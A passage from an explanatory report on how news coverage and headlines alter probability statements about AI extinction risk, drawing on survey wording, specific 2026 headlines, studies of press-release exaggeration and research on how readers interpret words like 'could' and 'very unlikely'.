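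The second version asked only about extinction or disempowerment from losing control of AI, yet its median was twice as high as the first version's. Losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could lead to those outcomes, so its probability can't be higher than the probability for all of them together. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the gap suggests that the researchers' estimates depended partly on what the question brought to mind.

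Critics had other complaints about the wording. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought many questions assumed an "AI-doomer" perspective. He told Scientific American that some required respondents to assume that someone would eventually build a machine able to outperform humans at every task. That is true of a separate question about the long-run effects of such machines, but not of the three versions in the table. On the separate question, the median chance given for an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, was again 5%, and the mean was 9%.

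Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam regretted taking part in the survey because it did not specify how extinction would happen. Cristianini objected to the 22-word statement on similar grounds. A more specific survey might not have been less alarming, since the version of the question that mentioned losing control came closest to naming a mechanism and received the highest estimates.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, criticised the sample because AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. She also suspected that busy senior researchers were less likely to reply than junior people or people keen to be heard. About 86% of those invited did not take part, so any such bias could be large. Other critics pointed to funding from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that counts extinction from AI among its main concerns.

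Grace replied that it was important to know whether most AI researchers took existential risk seriously, and that at least one survey should ask. She also said she had written a detailed piece on the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction. Her team had tried to address earlier complaints about the sample by adding four venues to the two it had used before. Wherever the team checked, people from the original two venues had opinions very similar to those of the full sample. This is some evidence that the choice of technical conferences made little difference, but it can't show what ethics researchers or the people who ignored the invitation would have said.

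Scientific American's headline states that the survey "exaggerates" the risks, which no one could show without knowing how large the risks are. The subheading is more cautious, saying that the survey "may have been biased", and the article attributes this view to some researchers and includes Grace's response.

### Jacob Coxon's warning and a colleague's 10%, September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic after about four months there. He had previously worked at OpenAI. He accused both companies of racing towards "self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that would far exceed human abilities and could improve itself further. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The post had more than 150 million views within days.

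Coxon gave no probability, and this sentence was about what other people believed. Forlini's (2026) commentary for Fortune, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, quoted it correctly, but the headline attributes the belief to Coxon himself. He obviously shared it, so the change hardly misrepresents him. However, it omits the more newsworthy part of his claim, that many people inside the companies thought the same.

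The figure of more than 10% came from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on avoiding misaligned AI. He replied that Coxon was correct and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He considered the risk from existing models low. His post gave editors a probability, a time frame and a named source in about a dozen words.

Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* kept the probability and the time period in a long headline, but identified Hubinger only as an "Anthropic safety researcher". CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) and Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026), which links to a BBC report, omitted the time period. Readers could not tell from those two headlines whether Hubinger meant within ten years or at any time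 in the future, although Slashdot gave the period in its first sentence.

McGreevy (2026) kept the time period but dropped "could" in the Fox Business article *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*. Little is lost, because the percentage already expresses the uncertainty. The omission may even make the claim clearer, since a 10% chance that AI "could" kill everyone might mean only a 10% chance that it will be able to.

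Dropping "more than" is a bigger change, because it turns a lower limit into an estimate. Maxwell (2026) did this in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, published on the local news site SFist. Someone who believed the chance was 40% could truthfully write ">10%". Maxwell also wrote that the 10% applied "without proper safeguards", a condition that does not appear in the post she quoted. If Hubinger had already allowed for the chance that safeguards would work, his estimate without them would be higher than 10%, and readers who applied the 10% only to that case would understate his overall estimate.

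The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) puts the number in its subheading rather than its headline. The subheading also changes "within the next decade" to "within the decade", which could mean by 2030.

*10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (Chen, 2026), published on the small site Auton AI News, combines the two posts. Its headline attributes Hubinger's percentage to Coxon and gives it Coxon's deadline. If Hubinger's 10% were spread evenly over ten years, about four percentage points would fall before the end of 2030, so the headline's figure would be more than double the risk for that period. The article itself attributes the estimate to Hubinger and gives the correct period.

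Other researchers supported Coxon in words rather than numbers. Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, reported that Samuel Marks of Anthropic thought AI developers believed their technology could cause extinction, and that more senior staff were generally more worried. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, saw a "meaningful risk". Christiano's background might have made his opinion more useful to officials than Hubinger's, but "meaningful" is hard to put into a headline and even harder to interpret. Some people would call a 1% chance of extinction meaningful, while others would use the word only if the chance were 20%.

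Two headlines mention disagreement, but neither includes a number. In Constantin's headline, AI researchers back the warning "as the Pentagon rejects it". Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (2026) contrasts the insiders' fear with the view of security specialists, who wanted tighter oversight rather than panic. CBS News' headline, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026), also has no number and describes only what AI might become able to do.

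Several journalists criticised Coxon for being vague. Forlini wanted documents, examples and proposals that regulators could act on, and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News noted that Coxon had revealed no private information about either company. Coxon himself complained that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear privately. If he is right, some hedges in public statements make the speakers seem less worried than they are, and a headline that drops those hedges might be closer to what the speakers believe. Marks's remark about senior staff fits Coxon's account, but both men were describing private opinions that outsiders cannot check.

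### The Lancet report, October 2026

A month later, a commission of the medical journal The Lancet published a report listing 17 threats to human health before 2100. It singled out two that could cause extinction: nuclear war followed by global famine, and the malicious use of AI, including to make biological weapons. The World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission* introduced the malicious use of AI more mildly, as one of several threats with the potential to determine the health of billions.

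The commission described the likelihood of both as low and gave figures, which Anderson (2026) reported in *Is The World Ending?* for the news site Health Policy Watch. Superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record of predicting events, put the chance of AI-driven extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, and AI specialists put it at 3%. The figures came from a 2022 tournament with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various subjects, so they were four years old by the time of the report. They also seem to cover extinction from AI in general. If so, the chance from malicious use alone, the threat the commission listed, should be lower.

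Neither figure appeared in the headlines. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) kept the cause and added "This Century", but left the likelihood to the page's summary, which describes it as low. *Humanity could become extinct by 2100* (Williams, 2026) explains in its second paragraph that this is not a prediction and that experts consider the probability low. Dockrill's headline, *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (2026), also includes the phrase "Extinction Potential". Anderson's article gives the most careful account of the numbers, but in its headline the commission answers "Maybe" to the question of whether the world is ending, which suggests a chance higher than 0.4%.

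*Human extinction ‘now possible’ doctors warn* (Cribb, 2026) went further. The word "now" suggests that something has recently made extinction possible, though nuclear weapons have existed for eighty years. The first sentence strengthens "possible" to a "distinct possibility", which most readers would probably take to mean far more than 3%.

The largest error was in a Chinese headline. *《柳叶刀》警告 ：AI比核武器更可能毁灭人类* (2026), published by the news portal 凤凰网 (Phoenix), translates as "The Lancet warns: AI is more likely than nuclear weapons to destroy humanity". The article compares healthy years of life lost by 2100, about 10.4 billion from malicious AI and 9.35 billion from nuclear conflict. These totals measure harm to health and do not show which threat is more likely to kill everyone. By the same reasoning, obesity would be more likely than either to destroy humanity, because Anderson reports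 that it accounts for 23 billion years of health loss that policy could prevent. Further down, the article correctly reports that the commission considered both extinction risks low.

Europa Press' *Las 17 amenazas catastróficas que decidirán la salud humana antes de 2100* (2026) has a headline about 17 catastrophic threats that will decide human health, with no mention of AI or extinction. As with the UN panel's report, this is a fair summary of a document that is mostly about other subjects.

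Anderson also compared the commission's figures with Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% in a decade, which he noted was over three times what the specialists gave for the whole century. The gap is much wider over equal periods. Spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, a 3% risk is about 0.4% per decade, so Hubinger's estimate is roughly 26 times as high. Anderson then listed a 25% estimate from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, but Amodei was giving the chance of things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction.

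### Whether numbers survive better than words

Six of the eleven headlines on Coxon and Hubinger included the 10%. None of the seven on the Lancet report included the word "low" or an equivalent, and none included the report's own numbers. This suggests that numbers reach headlines more often than verbal hedges about probability, but not reliably. Hubinger's figure was surprisingly high and was the main news in a very short post. The Lancet's figures were small, differed by a factor of more than seven, and came from a long report on many threats. Any of these differences could explain why editors used Hubinger's figure and not the Lancet's. The 5% from the AI Impacts survey shows that a fairly small number can make headlines when it is the main finding.

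"Could" appeared in headlines more often than other hedges, probably because it is short and the sentence needs a verb anyway. It is in the Irish Times and LBC headlines about Clifford and in six of the eleven on Coxon and Hubinger, but in only one of the seven Lancet headlines. It is a poor substitute for "low", since it fits any probability.

Numbers can also be misreported in ways that vague phrases cannot. Coverage of the survey's 5% left out half of the event that the figure described, and coverage of Hubinger's 10% gave the wrong speaker and the wrong date. These mistakes are easy to prove because anyone can compare the coverage with the original post or question. A reader who thinks "extinction threat" is too strong for a 0.4% chance can't prove it this way, because the phrase doesn't specify a probability.

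## What studies of many articles found

Several research teams have measured how often news coverage changes a claim. They collected large sets of source documents and compared the wording of each with the news stories about it. Most of this work concerns health and science news, where researchers can check a story against a journal article.

### Exaggeration in press releases and in the news

*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases on health research, and 668 news stories about the same research, with the original journal articles. Twenty leading British universities had issued the releases in 2011. The researchers looked for three kinds of exaggeration: giving readers more direct advice than the scientists had given, presenting a correlation as a cause (for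 example, stating that wine causes cancer when the study had found only that drinkers had higher rates of it), and presenting the results of animal research as if they applied to people.

| Type of exaggeration | Releases that exaggerated | News that exaggerated, after an exaggerated release | News that exaggerated, after other releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause claimed from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
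| Animal results applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

On these figures, for each type of exaggeration, about 70% or more of the exaggerated stories followed a press release that exaggerated in the same way. Journalists added some of the exaggeration, but most was already in the universities' press releases.

Press offices seem to have gained little by exaggerating. For all three types, releases that exaggerated led to at least one news story about seven percentage points more often than those that didn't (57% against 50% for causal claims, for example). Chance could explain differences of that size, but the sample was too small to rule out a real advantage of about 20 points. Releases with a caveat about cause and effect led to news 69% of the time, compared with 51% for those without one, but few releases had one.

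The researchers only observed what happened, so they could not prove that press releases caused the exaggeration in the news. For example, a scientist might exaggerate to both a press officer and a reporter. The release and the story would then contain the same exaggeration even if the reporter had never read the release.

Later work supports the result for causal claims but not the one for advice. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) found in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* that 69% of news stories overstated causal claims when the press release had done so, and 16% when it had not. They reported that the result for advice had not replicated in a newer sample, probably because exaggerated advice is hard to define.

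Bratton and colleagues also checked whether press officers had changed their habits after the 2014 study attracted wide attention. The share of releases that overstated causation fell from 28% in the first half of 2014 to 13% in the first half of 2015. The share of news stories that did so fell from 30% to 20%, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers showed why news stories would improve less than releases. If 70% of stories overstate causation after an overstated release, and 15% do so after any other release, cutting overstated releases from 28% to 13% would reduce overstated stories only from about 30% to 22%.

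Some exaggeration starts in the journal article, before any press officer is involved. Bratton and colleagues estimated that 40% of the articles in their sample that were based on correlations made causal claims. The scientists had overstated their own results, much as the GO-Science officials changed their own warning when they summarised it.

Studies of health press releases are only a partial guide to coverage of official AI reports, since the headlines about GO-Science's warning did not come from the press release. Reporters are also more likely to open the original document when it is a government report about human extinction than when it is a routine paper about diet.

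### A randomised trial of caveats

In *Claims of causality in health news* (2019), Adams, Challenger and colleagues tested whether adding caveats to press releases leads to more caveats in the news. Nine British press offices sent them draft releases before publication, and the researchers randomly assigned 312 releases to four groups. For one group, they suggested making the headline and main claims match the evidence, with words such as "may" or "linked to" for correlations. For another, they suggested adding a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect. A third group received both suggestions, and the control group received a suggestion for an irrelevant change, such as "drink" for "beverage". Press officers could reject any suggestion. The team then coded 2,257 news stories without knowing which group each release had been in.

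The researchers analysed the results in two ways. One was an intention-to-treat analysis, which compares the groups as they were randomly assigned, whether or not press officers accepted the suggestions. This is the standard way to analyse a trial because it keeps the groups alike in everything except the suggestion. In this analysis, 15% of news stories included a statement about cause and effect when the researchers had tried to add one to the release, compared with 10% when they had not. That difference could be due to chance.

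The comparison was weak because the releases in the different groups ended up too similar. Many press officers had started writing caveats on their own. Over 30% of draft releases about observational studies already had one, up from under 10% in 2014 and 2015. Press officers also rejected about four in ten of the suggested caveats. An estimated 40% of the final releases in the caveat groups contained a statement about cause and effect, compared with 17% of the others. Even if a fifth of the news stories based on releases with such a statement repeated it, the 23-point gap between releases would shrink to less than five points in the news, which would be hard to detect in a trial of this size.

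An as-treated analysis compares releases by what they actually contained, regardless of their original groups. In this analysis, 20% of news stories included a statement about cause and effect when the release had one, compared with fewer than 1% when it did not.

This shows that journalists almost never add such a caveat themselves. It does not prove that the caveat in the release caused the one in the news, because press officers, not chance, decided which releases carried one. The offices that accepted caveats may also have worked with more careful scientists, who warned reporters directly. But reporters read releases and borrow from them, so the caveats in releases most likely caused at least part of the gap.

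The same result suggests that a careful document often does not lead to careful news. Even when the release included the caveat, four out of five stories omitted it. The coders counted a caveat anywhere in the story, so presumably fewer than one in five headlines had one.

Single cautious words carried over better than whole sentences. In coverage of observational studies, 56% of news headlines used cautious wording when the press release's headline did, compared with 23% when it did not. This was also an as-treated comparison. The trial's only clear result under random assignment was for headlines too. The share that matched the strength of the evidence rose from 52% to 56% when the researchers had suggested better wording, and most of the gain came from releases that received both suggestions.

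If AI news works like health news, GO-Science's "highly unlikely" would have been more likely to reach headlines if it had been in the main sentence of the warning rather than a separate one. However, Adams and colleagues did not test words that express probability, and an editor might be more willing to print "may" than "highly unlikely", which makes the story less dramatic.

Including caveats in press releases did not seem to reduce news coverage. Under random assignment, 53% of releases in the caveat groups led to news, compared with 56% of the others, a difference well within chance. In the as-treated comparison, which grouped releases by whether they actually contained caveats, 66% of those with caveats led to news, compared with 52% of those without.

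### Whether news makes findings sound more certain

The studies of press releases looked for exaggeration, so they offer little evidence about changes in the other direction. Pei and Jurgens (2021) measured changes in both directions in *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*. They found that American news stories expressed less certainty about a scientific finding, on average, than the abstract of the original paper. This contradicts the common belief that journalists simply delete hedges.

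The researchers first asked trained annotators to rate how certain a finding sounded on a six-point scale. The annotators agreed well for such a subjective task. The researchers then trained a language model on these ratings to score findings nobody had rated. The best version's scores had a correlation of 0.70 with human ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match.

The researchers paired sentences from abstracts with sentences from news stories when the two shared enough words to be about the same finding. This gave 6,586 pairs, and of the 70 they checked by hand, 63 were correctly matched. They also adjusted for differences such as scientific field and sentence length.

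Counting hedges would have been a poor way to measure certainty. In the rated sentences, the number of hedges had a correlation of only 0.55 with certainty, accounting for about 30% of the variation. Pei and Jurgens give the example "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship", which is plainly uncertain but contains no hedge from their list. A model that used only hedge words could not predict the ratings at all. So a headline can drop a hedge without sounding more certain, or keep one and still sound confident.

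Journalists added some kinds of uncertainty and removed others. They were more likely to make numbers vague, perhaps writing "roughly" where the scientists had given an exact figure, and to express doubt about the size or probability of an effect. But they were more likely to drop the scientists' expressions of doubt, such as "we suspect". On average, they added more uncertainty than they removed, although the result is better evidence of the direction of the change than of its size.

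The method may have missed the most heavily rewritten findings, because it would not have paired a sentence that shared few words with the abstract. Short, dramatic paraphrases might be especially likely to drop a qualification. Pei and Jurgens also took news sentences from places where a reporter used a verb such as "find" or "conclude", so the result does not apply to headlines.

A smaller comparison based on human ratings found changes in both directions. In *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*, Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024) had people with relevant degrees rate 800 pairs of findings, each matching a sentence from a paper with one from a news story or tweet about it. Certainty, rated on a four-point scale, changed in 60% of pairs. It rose in about 33%, so it fell in about 27%.

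The balance shifted when the researchers merged the four levels of certainty into two. 15% of the findings that were certain in the paper became uncertain in the report, and 13% of the uncertain ones became certain. Most of the other changes were small, and the most common was from "somewhat certain" to "certain".

Some of these changes are probably rating errors. Different annotators' ratings of the same sentences had an average correlation of only 0.44, so two sentences that expressed equal certainty could easily receive different scores. The researchers reduced this problem by giving more weight to reliable annotators, but could not remove it. They also left out pairs with almost identical wording, which makes change look more common than it is in news generally.

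The team then trained models on the ratings and applied them to a much larger set of pairs. The vast majority of tweets sounded more certain than the paired paper, but the increase was smaller in news stories. The models often misjudged certainty, so these results are rougher than the human ratings.

The change in scope was more one-sided. News reports were more general than the paper in 42.5% of pairs and less general in 28.5%. Tweets were more general in 67% of pairs. In one example, a finding about fathers and adolescents became a claim about parents and kids. Dropping a condition from a warning about AI has a similar effect, because the reader no longer knows when the claim applies. The Express Tribune made the same kind of mistake when it changed "certain software tasks" to AI tasks in general.

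Wührl and colleagues disagree with Pei and Jurgens about the average change in certainty, but neither study shows that news coverage nearly always makes a finding sound firmer. Their methods differ enough to explain the disagreement. Wührl and colleagues used human ratings of 800 pairs, which included tweets, while Pei and Jurgens compared abstracts only with news and used a model to score certainty.

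### Certainty about a finding and the probability of a disaster

These studies measured how confident a statement sounds or whether it claims a cause. None measured how the stated probability of a future disaster changes as it is reported. A person can be very confident that a risk is small, as in "We are sure the chance is below 1%." A less certain statement, such as "Disaster cannot be ruled out," is consistent with a much higher chance.

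A change that lowers certainty can therefore make a disaster seem more likely. Suppose a report states that "AI is highly unlikely to cause human extinction" and the headline becomes "AI could cause human extinction". A rater might score the headline as less certain, because "could" is a weaker claim than "highly unlikely", even though the headline is more alarming. Adding "possibly" to a claim about a new drug makes it more modest, but in a story about a tail risk the word may replace the only sign that the risk was small. Bengio's remark at the UN launch that science "currently cannot guarantee" safety also sounds uncertain, but the uncertainty does not make it less worrying. So the finding that news sounds less certain than scientific abstracts does not show that coverage of AI catastrophe is too cautious.

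The work on press releases is more useful here because it mainly shows how reporters use their sources. They tend to state claims as strongly as the source does, and they rarely add caveats that the source left out. There is no obvious reason this would be true of health news but not AI news. But the rates, such as 20% for caveats, could be quite different for a sentence about the odds of extinction.

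### How often news about AI mentions extinction

The largest counts of articles suggest that extinction was a minor theme in AI coverage, at least until late 2024. Some in the industry have a different impression. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes technologists who complain of "relentlessly negative coverage" and stories about killer robots.

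Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected English-language news about AI published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used the language model GPT-4o to find 16,312 articles that described at least one harm from AI and to sort the harms into categories. Existential risks, which included human extinction and loss of control over AI, appeared in 7.24% of these articles. Social harms such as lost jobs and election misinformation appeared in 50.6%, and legal and rights problems in 32.9%.

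The 7.24% applies only to articles that mentioned a harm. The researchers had started with 42,853 articles on AI, so those about existential risk made up just under 3% of the total. Still, a University of Nottingham blogger's search of a news database for articles on AI and "existential risk" returned over 2,000 in June 2023, just after Clifford's interview.

Existential risks appeared in 9.1% of harm articles from right-leaning outlets and 6.8% of those from left-leaning ones. Europe and the Middle East had the highest regional share, at 9.0%. Many articles were behind paywalls, and the team obtained only about a quarter of those they wanted, so the results mostly describe news that is free to read.

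The measured share of coverage about catastrophe depends heavily on how a study categorizes risks. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos applied a different list of risks to 12,385 articles from six countries over the same period. This list puts extinction in a category called "AI system safety, failures and limitations", which appeared in 20.0% of the American articles. The category also includes ordinary faults, such as ChatGPT guardrails that users can easily break, so the figure can't be read as the share of coverage about catastrophe. Within this category, left-leaning outlets mostly wrote about such faults, while right-leaning outlets wrote more about mass harm, including the possibility of AI "annihilat[ing] humankind in some sort of existential catastrophe".

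These counts measure how often extinction came up, but not how likely the articles made it sound. Both lists sort harms by type, so an article that called extinction highly unlikely could fall into the same category as one that called it imminent. An article that mentioned extinction only to dismiss it would also fall into that category if the model summarised the idea as a harm.

*Disappointment or hype* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) analysed 208 articles about AI published in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022. Coders recorded a drawback of AI in the same way whether the article presented it as possible or certain, unless the article called it unlikely. The study therefore can't show how often "could" became "will". It did find that the newspapers were fairly cautious and gave more attention to current uses of AI than to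 speculation about the future. Articles were more positive when the only people discussing an AI product were those who developed or sold it.

Caution in AI news may also have little to do with AI. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) compared 8,924 articles about AI from North America, China, India and the Middle East with 4,000 articles on other subjects from the same outlets. They used two language models to identify each story's lesson and whether its tone was negative. North American stories about AI were the most likely to teach caution. An estimated 33% had a negative tone, compared with 13–15% in the other regions. But North American news on other subjects was even more negative, at 41%.

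The gap in cautionary lessons between North America and the other regions was 15.1 percentage points, but it shrank to 5.0 points when Piper and Pearman adjusted for tone. They concluded that most of the extra caution reflected the general negativity of North American news. The adjustment may be too large, since an author's worry about AI can itself make a story's tone negative. The comparison with other subjects avoids this problem and supports the same conclusion.

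The words that set North American stories apart included "skepticism", "risk", "exploitation", "greed" and "bias". Most of these suit a story about an unfair hiring tool better than one about extinction. A newspaper can strongly criticize AI companies while hardly mentioning tail risks, so a policymaker who reads a lot of negative news about AI may not have read much about catastrophe.

All these samples end by October 2024, and coverage has changed since. When Coxon's resignation post spread in September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic as millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely estimate the odds of extinction. It reported odds of 10%, 20% and sometimes far higher. A count that included that month would probably find that more than 7% of articles about AI harms mention extinction, and that more of those articles give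 a number.

### Errors in summaries written by AI

Readers increasingly get the news through AI systems that shorten it again. The best test of what such systems do to qualifications is *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025), by Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts, looking for conclusions that had become broader, as when "the treatment was effective in these patients" turns into "the treatment is effective".

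Most of the models overgeneralised even when the researchers asked for accuracy. Three of them, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B, did so in 26–73% of cases. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were almost five times as high for AI summaries as for summaries written by people. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones. But all the models tested date from early 2025 or before, and much more capable ones have since replaced them.

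An overgeneralised summary of an AI risk report would mention the catastrophe but omit its conditions, turning a warning about badly controlled future systems into one about AI as a whole. However, Peters and Chin-Yee tested summaries of scientific findings, so it is not yet known how often a model would drop a phrase like "highly unlikely" from a risk report.

In 2025, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, tested four AI assistants (ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity) on news. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Serious sourcing faults, such as missing or misleading attributions, affected 31% of the answers, and major accuracy errors affected 20%. Sourcing faults matter for official documents because an assistant can present a commissioned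 report as government policy, as headlines already do.

News articles can also contain AI wording before a reader asks for a summary. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports on a study that ran detection software on more than 185,000 articles from the summer of 2025. Articles written partly or wholly by AI were more common at newspapers with a circulation below 100,000, though a minority of those papers accounted for much of the use. Many of these articles also appeared in print.

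Readers can ask an AI assistant follow-up questions, which they can't do with a headline. Someone who sees "AI could wipe out humanity" can ask how likely the original report said this was, and an assistant with access to the document may find the answer. Neither of the 2025 tests measured how well assistants answer such questions.

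## How people interpret "could", "unlikely" and "a small chance"

Readers can misunderstand a hedge even when a headline keeps it. In 1951, the office of Sherman Kent, an American intelligence official, warned the US government that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Kent what odds that meant. In his 1964 article *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalls answering that his own estimate was about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The chairman was startled, because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds.

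Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had in mind, and found that they had disagreed about the risk without noticing. One had been thinking of odds of about 20 to 80, another of 80 to 20, and the rest of something in between.

Kent wanted analysts to use a short list of phrases with fixed odds, in which "unlikely" meant about a 25% chance. He gave no odds for "possible", "could" and "may", which he reserved for important events whose probability nobody could estimate. GO-Science's "insufficient evidence to rule out" would fit this use. But Kent admitted that people also say "possible" when they mean a low chance, perhaps below 20% or 40%, so a reader can't tell whether the writer has a low estimate or none. Some colleagues, whom he called the "poets", objected that fixed definitions gave language a false precision, and Kent gave up trying to make the list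 official.

Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports a survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers, who matched phrases to percentages in steps of ten. Most analysts put "unlikely" within ten points of 20%, and "some slight chance" within ten points of 10%. For "could", the most common answer was 50%, but only 60% of analysts came within ten points of it, fewer than the 70% Wark required for a consensus.

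When an experiment finds that readers put "could" or "possible" at about 50%, they don't necessarily mean even odds. Wark recorded a range as its midpoint, so an analyst who thought "could" covered everything from 10% to 90% was counted as answering 50%. People who have no idea may also choose 50%.

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes a later review of 20 studies, in which Mosteller and Youtz found broad agreement about most of 52 expressions, but notably not about "possible". *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022) includes "it cannot be ruled out" among phrases too vague to be useful.

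### "Could" and the most extreme outcomes

People tend to use "can" and "could" for the most extreme outcome in a range, and listeners then take that outcome to be fairly probable. Psychologists call this the extremity effect. In *Can > Will*, Teigen and Filkuková (2013) showed participants how much a product's performance varied and asked them to write natural sentences about it. When laptop batteries lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours, people wrote that a battery *will* last 1.5 or 2.5 hours, but that it *can* last 3.5 hours. In experiments of this kind, as few as 5–10% of batteries lasted that long. Yet people who were asked what "can" implied thought such outcomes were probable.

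*People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes (not extreme ones)* (Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen, 2023) used a similar chart for jeans that shrink in the wash. The last row of this table, calculated from the paper's numbers, adds up the pairs that shrank by each amount or more.

| Shrinkage | 0.6 cm | 0.8 cm | 1.0 cm | 1.2 cm | 1.4 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of jeans | 20 | 80 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
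| Share of all pairs | 7% | 27% | 33% | 27% | 7% |
| Share that shrank at least this much | 100% | 93% | 67% | 33% | 7% |

A speaker who followed the usual pattern would say that these jeans can shrink by 1.4 cm, although only 7% of them shrank that much. A listener who hadn't seen the chart might put the chance at about 50%, which is a typical reading of "possible" but roughly seven times too high.

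Juanchich and colleagues describe a climate experiment in which participants called a 45 cm sea-level rise "possible" when it made up 10% of the outcomes in a chart. The same participants then estimated the probability of that rise at 50%.

There is mixed evidence for a more charitable explanation, that people take "jeans can shrink by 1.4 cm" to mean *up to* 1.4 cm. A high probability would then be correct, because every pair in the chart shrank by 1.4 cm or less. "Up to" was also the most common addition to the "can" sentences in the 2013 experiments. However, when Juanchich and colleagues checked how people understood such predictions, only a minority took the value as the upper or lower end of a range, and this reading was not associated with higher estimates.

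*It can become 5 °C warmer* (Teigen, Filkukova and Hohle, 2018) found the extremity effect in five experiments on global warming, sea-level rise and other climate issues. The effect appeared in English and Norwegian, and with "could", "may" and "possible" as well as "can".

People rarely choose extreme outcomes when they can use any words they like. In the first of the 2023 experiments, 114 British adults completed the sentence "It is … that the battery will last for … hours", and a similar one about jeans. Only 15% of the usable answers named an extreme value. Most people chose a middle value and called it "likely", "expected" or something similar. They still put its probability at 64% on average, when only about 30% of the products in the charts had that value. So people seem to prefer extremes only with particular words, but to overestimate probabilities more generally.

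Most participants could read the charts. In a later experiment, 225 people estimated how many batteries or jeans fell within a range they had chosen, and their estimates had a correlation of at least 0.85 with the true number. When they estimated the probability of that range, the correlation with the true number was only about 0.45. A count of past cases may therefore be easier to use than a probability, but no such count exists for AI catastrophes.

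Like the people describing batteries, officials who use worst-case wording attach "could" to the most extreme outcome. But the participants were judging measured quantities and could see the whole range. No chart shows the range of outcomes for AI disasters, and most people have stronger opinions about human extinction than about how much jeans shrink. The experiments give good reason to expect that readers will overestimate a disaster that "could" happen, but can't show by how much.

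The 2023 experiments may also help explain why extreme predictions appeal to journalists. In the last three, participants judged predictions of extreme outcomes as correct as predictions of the most common outcome. They found the extreme predictions less useful but more interesting.

### Why "very unlikely" sounds more probable than intended

The IPCC defines "very unlikely" as a chance of less than 10%. Verma, Howgego and Padma noted that the definitions typically appear in an appendix, in their report on an international study led by the psychologist David Budescu. His team asked more than 10,000 people in 24 countries what the panel's phrases meant. Across 25 samples and 17 languages, people gave probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, putting "very likely" too low and "very unlikely" too high.

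Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) reported that members of the public interpreted "very unlikely" as a 41% chance on average. If a writer used the phrase to mean 5%, a reader with that interpretation would think the probability was about eight times as high as the writer intended.

A few very high answers can pull up an average, as they did in the survey of AI researchers. Individual answers from a smaller experiment are more encouraging. Juanchich, Shepherd and Sirota (2020), in *Negations in uncertainty lexicon affect attention, decision-making and trust*, gave people sentences from IPCC reports and a button that displayed the official definitions. For "very unlikely", 65% of estimates from 196 American participants and 44% of estimates from 198 British students fell between 0% and 10%. Many people therefore understand the phrase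 as intended, but too few for a writer to rely on it.

The same thing happens with American intelligence terms. In an experiment with 924 people, *Verbal probabilities* found that readers gave "almost no chance" a higher probability than the official guidelines do, and "almost certainly" a lower one. People who were better with numbers stayed somewhat closer to the guidelines. Dhami and Mandel report the same shift toward the middle of the scale among security practitioners.

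The simplest remedy is to print the numbers beside the words, as in "very unlikely (less than 10%)". In Budescu's international study, this brought readers closer to the intended meaning and helped them tell the phrases apart. According to Dhami and Mandel, numbers in brackets raised agreement with the IPCC's ranges from 28% to 54% in one experiment, which still left almost half of the interpretations outside those ranges. Putting the definitions in a separate table or a pop-up is less reliable, because only about half of participants looked at them.

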